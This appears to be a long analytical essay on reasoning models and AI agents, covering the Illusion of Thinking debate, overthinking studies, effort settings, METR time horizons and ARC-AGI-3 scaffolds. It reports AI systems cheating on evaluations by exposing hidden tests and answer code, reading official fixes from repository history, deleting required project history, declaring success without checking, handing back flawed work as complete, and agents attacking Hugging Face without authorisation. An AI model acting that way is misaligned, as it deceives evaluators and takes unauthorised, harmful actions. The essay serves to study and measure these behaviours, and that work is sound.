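*The Illusion of Thinking*, published by Apple researchers in June 2025, reported a much less favourable result about long tasks. It compared reasoning models with similar models that do not reason at length, such as R1 with V3, on puzzles that the researchers could make steadily harder. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one.

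On easy puzzles, the ordinary models did as well as the reasoning models or better, and used fewer tokens. The reasoning models did better on puzzles of medium difficulty. On hard puzzles, the accuracy of both fell to zero, though thinking delayed the collapse. The reasoning models also cut back their thinking as they neared that point, according to InfoQ's *Apple's Illusion of Thinking Paper Explores Limits of Large Reasoning Models* (2025). Many readers took Apple's paper to show that these models do not really reason.

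The collapse may instead come from compounding errors. A Tower of Hanoi with *n* disks takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves. If a model gets 99.9% of its moves right and never recovers from a mistake, it solves seven disks (127 moves) 88% of the time, ten disks (1,023 moves) 36% of the time, and 13 disks (8,191 moves) almost never. A constant error rate can therefore look like a sudden loss of ability. Sinha and colleagues argue that this is what happened, and that the models had the right plan, since they followed it correctly for many moves before making a mistake. Dubach's *Not All AI Skeptics Think Alike* reports that Apple found the collapse at the same point even when the prompt contained an algorithm for the solution. This fits their argument, because the algorithm should have helped if the models had lacked a plan.

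Compounding doesn't explain why the models thought less as the puzzles became harder. According to Dubach, some critics suggest the models avoid writing out hundreds of moves. *Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), whose human author credits the model Claude Opus with most of the writing, argues that the automatic grading could mistake a limit on output, or an unsolvable puzzle, for a failure to reason. It recommends that researchers accept other forms of solution, so a model can show it understands a method without writing out every move.

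Khan, Madhavan and Natarajan (2025), in *A Comment On "The Illusion of Thinking"*, relate the result more directly to agency. They accept that performance fell off a "reasoning cliff" but attribute the drop to an "agentic gap", because the models had to solve the puzzles without tools. In their abstract, they describe a model that got past the cliff when it had tools, and conclude that the failures reflect "an otherwise capable mind lacking the tools for action".

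This reply is persuasive about the puzzles. With a Python tool, a model can solve the Tower of Hanoi by writing a short program that makes every move correctly, so a test that forbids tools is little evidence of how an agent would do on the same puzzle. But the reply supports the claim that the model is an agent less than its language suggests. If the model succeeds only when other software runs its program, the ability belongs to the model and the software together.

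With the tool, the model also no longer has to follow a long procedure by itself, which is part of what Apple was testing. Agents sometimes have to do this because, although a program can move disks, it can't easily decide whether each of 200 customer complaints deserves a refund. Sinha and colleagues point out that even calling the right tools in the right order takes reliable execution.

### Thinking in place of acting

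A model working on a real task also has to decide when to stop thinking and get information from its environment. In *The Danger of Overthinking*, Cuadron, Li and colleagues (2025) studied this choice in software engineering. They ran 19 models, including o1 and R1, on SWE-bench Verified using the same scaffold and recorded about 4,000 complete runs. They defined overthinking as relying too much on internal reasoning while failing to seek or use outside feedback.

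They found three patterns. In analysis paralysis, the agent keeps planning and makes little progress. In rogue actions, after an error, it issues several dependent actions at once without waiting for the results. In premature disengagement, it gives up or declares success based on what it predicts will happen. In the shop example, an agent would show premature disengagement if it edited the test and reported that it now passes without running it.

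Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored each run for overthinking from 0 to 10. Its instructions described the patterns without using the word "overthinking", and its input left out whether the repair had worked. Its scores agreed well with those of four experts on a sample of 20 runs. Reasoning models averaged 3.5 and other models 2.2. Each extra point was associated with a drop in the share of problems solved of about 8 percentage points for reasoning models and 16 for the others.

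This doesn't show that overthinking caused the failures. A hard problem may lead to both a long plan and a failed repair, and models with different scores also differ in many other ways. The definition of overthinking also includes bad decisions about acting, such as ignoring an error message, so some connection with failure is almost guaranteed. For o1, the scorer could see only the agent's actions, because OpenAI hides the reasoning.

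With its effort setting on high, o1 solved 29.1% of the problems, compared with 21.0% on low, and scored slightly lower for overthinking (2.4 against 2.8). This complicates the idea that o1 simply thought too much, as more reasoning tokens apparently helped it use the environment. The high setting cost $1,400 in total and the low one $400.

Cuadron and colleagues then ran the low setting twice on each problem and kept the run with the lower overthinking score. This solved 27.3% of the problems and cost $800. Choosing from three runs solved 30.3% and cost $1,200, which was slightly more solved than with one run on the high setting, for less money. The score therefore gives some indication of which run will succeed, though some of the gain may come from having several attempts to choose from.

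Changing the interface had a larger effect. When o1 used OpenAI's own function calling instead of writing actions as ordinary text, its success rate on the high setting rose from 29.1% to 47.7%, and its overthinking score fell from 2.4 to 1.1. Function calling may not account for all of that gain, since it raised o1's score only from 36% to 41% on a separate benchmark of multi-turn tool use. Still, much of what looked like a preference for thinking over acting in early 2025 may have been difficulty with the format for actions, which METR had also noticed in o1.

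### More thought per step, or more steps

In *Thinking vs. Doing*, Shen, Bai and colleagues (2025) studied how an agent should spend a limited number of tokens. They tested Gemma 3 12B, a fairly small Google model, on 62 tasks from WebArena, a set of copies of ordinary websites such as a shop and a discussion forum. The agent could take up to 30 steps per task. It succeeded 15% of the time when prompted to choose actions directly, and 24% of the time when prompted to write a chain of thought before each action.

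From that baseline, they spent additional tokens in three ways:

- Longer thought: after the model had reasoned about a step, software told it to wait and think again, up to four times.
- More candidates: the model proposed three, five or seven actions at each step, and software took a majority vote.
- More interaction: when the model announced that it had finished, software told it to reconsider, and it could then continue to act.

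More interaction gave the best results for a given number of tokens and raised the success rate to at least 28%. With longer thinking, the success rate levelled off at around 26%, and voting helped least. Telling the model to think again changed its action only 15% of the time, and usually it just reordered subtasks. In one of the runs with more interaction, the model displayed an address it was supposed to change, then corrected its mistake by going back and clicking the edit button.

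Shen and colleagues explain that longer thinking "simply reorganizes information that the agent already has", whereas each new step can bring in new information. The earlier derivation for o1 leads to the same conclusion. It applies between any two observations in a loop because, until the next result arrives, the model can only work with the information it already has, as o1 does in a single call.

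The experiment is small. A rise from 24% to 28% of 62 tasks is about three tasks, and the gap between more interaction and longer thought is one or two. Gemma's chain of thought also came from a prompt, and a model trained by reinforcement learning to reason might make much better use of an instruction to think again. When asked to reconsider too often, the agent sometimes replaced a correct answer with a wrong one.

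Shen and colleagues then trained the model on its own successful attempts, raising the limit on steps from 10 to 30 as training progressed. On WebVoyager, a set of 427 tasks on live websites, the trained model succeeded 64.8% of the time, compared with 55.8% without training. Training with a constant limit of 10 steps gave 59.1%, and a constant limit of 30 gave only 45.2%, because the agent drifted into aimless exploration before it had learned to finish simple tasks. As the agent learned to take more steps, its thinking at each step became shorter.

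That saving led to mistakes in some runs. Asked for a software project created in 2022, the trained agent found one from 2021, wrote that the project did not meet the criteria, and submitted it anyway. Shen and colleagues suggest that thinking longer at that step could have prevented the mistake. The agent already had the information it needed, so another search would not have helped.

### Turning up the effort in current agents

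Most companies now let developers set how much a reasoning model thinks, which makes controlled comparisons easier. In the first large set of these comparisons, the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, Kapoor and colleagues tested four models at two settings each: o4-mini on low and high, and three Claude models with thinking off and on. The higher setting gave equal or lower accuracy in 21 of 36 combinations of model, scaffold and benchmark.

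The abstract overstates this by saying that higher effort reduced accuracy in the majority of runs, since the 21 include ties. If effort made no difference, we would expect about half the combinations to favour each setting, so the count shows only that the benefit was unreliable. The "high" setting for the Claude models was also 4,096 tokens of thinking, which is small by later standards.

In *What Effort Level Should I Choose?*, Sun, Kwon and colleagues (2026) repeated the comparison with eight current models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and three versions of GPT-5.6. For each model and benchmark, they varied the effort and kept the tasks, prompts and scaffold the same. At higher effort, the models usually solved more tasks in total but failed some they had solved at lower effort. On the 89 command-line tasks in Terminal-Bench, GPT-5.6 Sol solved five tasks at "xhigh" effort that it had failed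 at "high", but failed eight that it had solved at "high".

Each agent task ran only once per setting, so many of these losses may be luck. In a follow-up with four runs per task on another benchmark, such reversals occurred about as often as chance would predict. The evidence that effort changes how agents work is stronger. On software tasks from SWE-Bench Pro that GPT-5.6 Sol solved at every setting, the average run grew from 14.7 model calls on low effort to 28.4 on xhigh, and its cost rose from $0.27 to $1.24.

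Switching thinking off can also lengthen a run. On tasks that GPT-5.6 Luna, another version of the model, solved at every setting, it needed 21.5 calls without thinking and 5.4 with low effort. Running it without thinking cost over four times as much. A little thinking apparently saved many actions, though a lot of it led to more. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that thinking only improves each step, because it also changes how many steps the agent takes.

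More thinking also changes the kinds of reasoning that agents do. *How Do AI Agents Waste Your Money?* (2026) sorted agents' reasoning into eight categories. As effort rose, agents could spend a smaller share of their reasoning drawing conclusions from what they already had, and more on retrieving information, interpreting results, checking work and recovering from errors. In Sun and colleagues' runs, agents also checked their work more at higher effort. For Claude Sonnet 5 on Terminal-Bench, the average number of checking steps rose from 6.6 at the lowest setting to 12.3 at the highest on tasks that it passed at both, and from 4.3 to 5.5 on tasks that it failed at both, so much of the extra checking did not affect the outcome. In one run at maximum effort, GLM-5.2 checked its work more than at lower effort but deleted part of a project's history that the task required it to keep, while its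 lower-effort run passed.

Some of the extra activity was a search for the official repair, which could be found in the history of each code repository in the original SWE-Bench Pro. GPT-5.6 Sol read it on 15.9% of tasks at low effort and 75.0% at xhigh. When Sun and colleagues removed the history and restricted network access, Sol's success rate at xhigh fell from 77.3% to 59.1%. Finding the repair is arguably a sign of agency, since nobody had told Sol where it was, but it inflates the apparent benefit of reasoning on the tasks themselves.

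Thinking can determine whether a model acts at all. *Same Context, Different Agents* (2026) tested OpenAI models on questions that they could investigate with data tools. Without thinking, GPT-5.4 often answered before looking at the data. With thinking at medium effort, it checked the data first more often, and its accuracy rose from 37% to 72% on one set of 104 tasks and from 8% to 43% on another set of 380.

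GPT-5.5 also tended to answer without using a tool, and more effort changed this only slightly. It answered without one on 78% of the first set at high effort, compared with 89% at its default setting, and its accuracy did not clearly improve. It was right 49% of the time when it used a tool and 20% when it did not, although it may have used tools on different kinds of question. More thinking therefore helps when it leads an agent to use a tool, but a higher effort setting does not guarantee that it will.

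Two other 2026 comparisons show how much the benefit depends on the task. In *ScrambleToolBench* (2026), higher reasoning effort raised the share of five-task episodes that Gemini 3.1 Pro fully completed from 55% to 100%, and from 10% to 90% in a harder version. Its token use hardly changed, because better reasoning led to fewer failed searches. Each figure comes from only 20 episodes. *An Experimental Design Approach to Evaluating Agentic AI's Autonomous Model Discovery* (2026) found apparent gains on only some measures when two agents built statistical models, while their token use and code length grew with effort.

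Agents are not yet good at judging how much thought a task needs. When Sun and colleagues let models choose an effort level from the task description, the models did not consistently do better than a random choice. A simpler rule worked better. The agent starts at the lowest effort and retries at the highest only if a check of the result fails. Compared with always using the highest effort, this raised GPT-5.6 Sol's success rate on Terminal-Bench from 83.0% to 88.6% and cut the cost by 17.4%. The comparison somewhat favors the rule, because it gives the agent a second attempt at every task it fails. The rule also needs a reliable external check, such as a benchmark's tests, which many real tasks lack.

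## Thinking for hours and working for days, mid-2025 to 2026

Thinking for hours and working for hours are separate abilities, because a model can think that long without acting, and an agent can work that long with only brief thinking between actions. In mid-2025, the clearest examples of each came from different systems. OpenAI demonstrated long thinking with a model that wrote mathematical proofs without tools, while METR measured autonomous work with agents that wrote and ran software. By late 2026, the same models could do both, although people still chose most of the work and often had to help with it.

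### Hours of thought on one problem

In July 2025, OpenAI announced that an experimental reasoning model had reached gold-medal standard on that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for secondary-school students. Contestants write proofs for six problems in two sessions of four and a half hours. The model solved five and scored 35 of 42 points. Google DeepMind reported the same score for a version of its Gemini model. On a forum for users of Lean, a programming language for writing proofs that a computer can check, Asher (2025) wrote that OpenAI's model had about as much time as the students and used no tools, code, internet access or Lean. He added that it was unclear how much computing power the model used.

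This is almost entirely thinking, and it lasted far longer than the few minutes that o1 usually took in 2024. Even without tools, each proof may not have come from a single call. Software could have sampled many attempts and picked one, as OpenAI's did at the 2024 programming Olympiad. Either way, the model had only the problem statement and what it had learned in training.

OpenAI then moved from contest problems to research. In February 2026, it ran an internal model on the ten problems of First Proof, a challenge set by leading mathematicians. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) notes that these problems need complete arguments in specialised fields, which are hard to check without expert review. In August, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented results on ten long-standing open problems. OpenAI says that an internal version of its Astra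 model found the arguments, that people used the same model to turn them into manuscripts, and that the model then formalised them. The tokens needed to find all ten solutions would have cost customers roughly $2,000, or $200 per problem. That is a modest amount of thinking for such results, though the figure may leave out problems on which the model failed.

OpenAI's best-known mathematical result came from agents. In September, the company announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, the question of whether the equations for fluid flow can break down in a smooth three-dimensional flow. It used an unreleased model that it described as significantly more capable than its flagship, GPT-6 Astra. In its announcement, quoted by Smithsonian Magazine, OpenAI credited "a group of agents" with the proof. About 10,000 agents worked for 88 hours, according to TNW, a technology news site. Quanta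 Magazine describes them as autonomous but under the direction of OpenAI's mathematicians. Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician who works on related problems, disagrees with OpenAI about how the work began, which makes the agents' own contribution harder to judge.

In October, OpenAI released 722 mathematics manuscripts by the same unreleased model. The number of manuscripts does not show whether the model wrote a given proof in a single call or used a scaffold to test examples with code and repair proofs that failed a check. The Navier–Stokes work used agents, but that does not establish that the other manuscripts came from agent loops.

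The difference matters less in mathematics than in most work, because the problem statement already determines the answer. When Lean rejects an agent's proof, the agent receives an observation, but a perfect reasoner could have predicted the rejection from the proof alone. Lean still helps a real model, which may miss an error however often it rereads its proof.

### What a time horizon measures

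METR's 50% time horizon, the best-known measure of long autonomous work, describes how difficult a task an agent can complete, with difficulty measured by how long the task takes a human expert. People often misread it as the time that an agent can keep running, an interpretation that METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explicitly rejects.

To estimate it, METR pays specialists in software, machine learning and security to attempt its tasks, and averages the times of those who succeed. It puts a model in a scaffold, adjusts the scaffold on a small set of practice tasks, and runs the agent six times on each test task. Reviewers look for runs that cheated. METR then fits a logistic curve, which gives the probability of success for each human task length. If the curve depends on the logarithm of that length, we can write it as

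*P*(success) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*H*)ᵏ),

where *t* is the human time, *H* is the 50% horizon and *k* determines how steeply success falls. When *t* equals *H*, the probability is one half.

The table shows an invented agent with a horizon of two hours and *k* = 1. The last column gives the success rates it would have with the same horizon if it made fatal errors at a constant rate, as in the compounding formula for long runs.

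| Human time for the task | Success on the logistic curve | Success with a constant error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 80% | 84% |
| 1 hour | 67% | 71% |
| 2 hours | 50% | 50% |
| 4 hours | 33% | 25% |
| 8 hours | 20% | 6% |

The logistic curve falls more slowly on long tasks. One reason real results could do the same is that some long tasks suit an agent and others do not. METR reports a horizon of around two hours and 17 minutes for GPT-5. It found that on tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A 50% success rate therefore does not mean that an agent has a 50% chance of success on each task.

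An agent with a two-hour horizon usually takes less than two hours to do a two-hour task. METR finds that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, because they write code more quickly and look up fewer things. An agent can also run for much longer than its horizon on easy work, such as waiting overnight for the shop's tests to finish.

METR also excludes work that only looks long. It would count 1,000 one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, since 1,000 people could do them in parallel. Its typical long task is debugging a complicated system, where each repair reveals a new problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier attempts. If all 10,000 Navier–Stokes agents ran for the full 88 hours, their combined running time was about a century, but we can't infer much about their time horizon from that without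 also knowing how much each step depended on the ones before it.

The measure is still relevant to autonomy because no person helps the agent during a test run. The horizon therefore indicates how large a task someone could hand over with a 50% chance of getting it back complete. Whether that chance is good enough depends on how serious a failure would be.

### From 40 minutes to a working week

*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports a horizon of about 40 minutes for the full o1. In January 2026, METR re-estimated the horizons of 14 models with a larger set of tasks, but the full o1 was not among them.

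| Model | 50% time horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 version | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 60 minutes | 32 to 106 minutes |
| o3 | 121 minutes | 74 to 201 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 214 minutes | 117 to 480 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 320 minutes | 170 to 729 minutes |

These figures imply that the horizon had doubled about every 89 days since 2024, compared with about every 196 days over the whole period since 2019. METR cautions that the trend depends somewhat on the choice of tasks. When it expanded the set from 170 to 228 tasks, its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%. Human times for the longest tasks are also uncertain, because METR had measured them for only five of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more and had estimated the rest. In March, METR corrected a statistical mistake that affected its measurements, so later figures for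 the same models may differ.

Every model in the table from Claude 3.7 Sonnet onwards can write a chain of thought before it acts, and developers were also training such models to use tools. The rise in the horizon therefore can't be attributed to long thinking or tool training alone.

To find an upper limit on a model's horizon, METR needs tasks that the model usually fails, and it had few of these left for later models. It estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with an interval from 5 to 66 hours, and Lee quotes a METR researcher who called the measurement "extremely noisy". In May 2026, METR reported a horizon of "at least 16 hours" for Claude Mythos Preview and warned that its tasks could not reliably measure anything longer.

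The cognitive scientist Marcus replied in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that Mythos Preview had exhausted the test only at the 50% level, and that the test still had plenty of room at success rates of 80% or 95%. He is right that the level matters a lot. On the invented curve above, the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon, and METR's 80% chart puts Mythos Preview at about four hours. But METR's 50% and 80% trends have risen in similar ways, so his objection is more about how long a task the models can do reliably than about whether they are improving.

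Cheating made the next measurement harder still. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected a higher rate of cheating than in any public model it had run in its ReAct scaffold. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the tests that would grade it. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR found that the estimated horizon depended heavily on how it detected and treated such runs. It also noted that the prompts in a scaffold can affect how often a model cheats. (OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's post.)

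In November 2026, METR addressed the shortage of hard tasks by adding much longer ones in Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). According to Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026), which relays a report by The Information, the best models, including GPT-6 Astra, could complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and the horizon was doubling roughly every 3.6 months. A 40-hour week is 60 times o1's figure.

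Astra is also the clearest example of a model that combines long thinking with long autonomous work. An internal version found the arguments for the ten mathematics problems, and the released model is among those that complete week-long software tasks.

### How much people still helped

METR's tasks are less messy than most jobs. Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that they are too unrealistic to support forecasts about replacing human workers, and he takes several of his reasons from METR's own paper. Software can score every task, no task involves other agents, and mistakes have severe consequences in very few of them. For example, an agent that deletes the shop's order records during a test only fails that run, but the same mistake might put a real shop out of business.

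The companies' own use of agents gives a different kind of evidence, because their researchers give the agents real work and step in when something goes wrong. OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (September 2026) that it had an "automated research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The report also said that over half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours in the previous six months had involved at least one human intervention. People also set the research priorities and decided which ideas and results to pursue. High-level planning made up a minimal share of what the agents wrote.

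By mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 eight-hour days of work from these agents for each day a person worked. Part of that total came from researchers running several agents at once, so it does not show how long any single agent worked on its own.

The company's November update, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), estimated how often agents succeeded without help.

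| Estimated human time for the task | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

The improvement in seven months is large. But these figures imply that an unaided agent had a 50% chance of success on OpenAI's own research tasks at a task length somewhere under four hours, compared with about a week for the best models on METR's tasks.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam finds a similar gap at a higher standard of reliability. He calculates that agents succeed 80% of the time on internal tasks of around nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. Forecasts based on benchmark scores would make those tasks 41 and 33 times longer, respectively. Naam concludes that the benchmarks badly overstate what agents can do in real work.

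Part of the gap comes from different ways of timing the work. METR times people who are new to a task, and someone who knows the code may finish much faster, perhaps ten times as fast by one estimate that Naam cites. The same work could therefore count as ten hours on METR's scale and one hour on OpenAI's. Naam's figure for OpenAI also includes his own adjustment for ambiguous or impossible requests. But a tenfold difference would not fully explain a gap of 33 or 41 times. Some of the remainder probably comes from what METR's tasks leave out, such as unclear goals and results that no program can check.

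Success also varied by type of work. OpenAI's agents succeeded unaided on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, but on only 35% of those for launching one and 25% of those for writing code for the systems that run its models. The overall success rate can therefore rise just because people learn which tasks to delegate. OpenAI warned that staff may have changed the tasks they gave to agents as the models improved, according to the Russian news report *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026).

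According to the same report, OpenAI's specialists in safety and the later stages of training credited people with all the main ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, though models had helped to carry them out. Some who worked on the earlier stage of training had developed solutions with Codex, and one thought an agent had suggested important ideas. The agents also tended to hand back work too soon. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* describes assignments that looked complete but contained mistakes that people had to correct.

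Elapsed time does not always show this kind of help. One engineer supervised AI agents for 11 days as they ported Bun, a program that runs JavaScript, to a new code base. That is a long run for the whole system, but its autonomy depends on how often the engineer had to correct the agents and how much of the plan was his.

Open-ended research was harder. Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents research questions from unpublished work. The agents did all the engineering, but the original researchers rejected both results. METR found a similar weakness in judgement in its November tests. It asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people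 at scoring philosophical arguments.

In an earlier METR experiment, six models tried to beat a public speed record for training a small language model, with a budget of up to $10,000 per run. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no real progress, while GPT-5.5 cut the training time by about 1% and Claude Opus 4.8 by about 1.5%. METR estimated that people spend roughly 16 hours, or $2,500, on each 1%, mostly on ideas that do not work. Even a small gain was difficult because volunteers had already improved the record dozens of times. The project's maintainer thought that about 70% of the agents' ideas were usable in principle, but that many were not very original.

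This pattern fits the way reinforcement learning relies on results someone can check, since it may take months to learn whether a research direction was a good choice. An agent can work for days towards a target that software can measure and still be poor at choosing targets.

An agent that needs help with research can still be hard to control. In July 2026, OpenAI agents under test attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The attack shows that agents can sustain a course of action that nobody has authorised. These agents would meet the criterion of continuing without human direction.

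### What ARC-AGI-3 shows about the model and the scaffold

An agent that works for days depends on its scaffold for memory. ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar turn-based games from the nonprofit ARC Prize, shows how much this can matter. The games come without instructions, so a player has to explore, work out the rules and the goal, and plan how to reach it. People can solve all of them.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* compares two scaffolds around the same model. In the Standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, Astra carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter uses OpenAI's own context-management features to preserve the model's hidden reasoning state between requests and to compress the history when a game becomes long.

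| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Suppose that pressing a switch opens a door on the far side of the board. In the Standard harness, Astra might record that the switch opens the door but not that it has already searched the corridor on the left, so it may search there again later. With the adapter, it is more likely to have a record of the search and of why it tried the switch. On the combinations of game and effort level that Astra solved with both scaffolds, it used 49% fewer tokens with the adapter and was about 3.7 times as fast. This would make sense if it no longer had to work out the same things twice.

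TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra scored 34 percentage points higher with the adapter and no reasoning than with the Standard harness and maximum reasoning. With reasoning switched off, the adapter should have little hidden reasoning to preserve, so most of the improvement at that setting probably came from keeping more of the history.

Extra thinking partly made up for poor memory on this benchmark. In the Standard harness, Astra's score rose from 17.5% at low effort to 62.7% at max. The extra thinking may have let it write better notes or work out again what it had lost. With the adapter, Astra scored 96.7% even without reasoning, which left little room for improvement.

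Astra's weights, the numerical parameters that training sets, were the same in both columns. If we judge an agent by how well it explores, remembers and reaches goals, then how good an agent Astra is depends on both its weights and the software that decides what the model reads at each turn. This is a problem for anyone who credits agency to the weights, but it agrees with the definitions that describe an agent as a whole system, scaffold included.

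This doesn't make the adapter the agent. The adapter mainly returns information that the model has already seen or written, and it doesn't choose moves or work out rules. The weights also make a large difference when the scaffold stays the same. In the Standard harness, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% and Astra 62.7%. Many reports compared Sol's 7.8% with Astra's 99.9%, which mixes the effects of a better model and a different scaffold. Separating the two fully would also require Sol's score with the same kind of adapter.

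Which scaffold gives the fairer picture of the model depends on what we want to know. ARC Prize thinks that a future general intelligence should be able to solve the games in the Standard harness, where the model has to decide what to keep. This is a real skill, and Astra showed a good deal of it by inventing a compact notation for the positions of objects, the rules and the next few moves. But the people who set the human baseline kept their memories between turns. A person who forgot everything except her notes would also play worse, and we would not normally consider someone less of an agent for remembering more than that.

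The comparison is imperfect because a person's memory is part of her, whereas a customer can replace Astra's memory with another company's software or remove it. The model can also extend its own scaffold. In a third setup, called PRO-LONG, ARC Prize let Astra run code. For one maze game with guards, Astra wrote programs to find routes, handle fights and predict patrols. It also wrote one to compare its predictions with what it observed. ARC Prize treats these results as the combined performance of the model and its tools. But Astra wrote the tools, so some of what the scaffold did in that game was the model's own work.

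Scaffolds do not always matter this much. When METR moved its tests to new software in January 2026, o3's horizon on the old tasks was 94 minutes with the old software and 78 with the new. On the larger set of tasks, the horizons were nearly the same, at 116 minutes with the old software and 119 with the new. Both versions let o3 work through a task in a continuous loop, whereas ARC Prize's two scaffolds differed in what the model could remember.

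Astra failed more than a third of the benchmark in the Standard harness. With the same weights and OpenAI's context features, it solved nearly all of the benchmark and needed fewer actions than the median human player on 96% of the levels. An evaluator who tested it only in the Standard harness would have underestimated the agent that customers could use.
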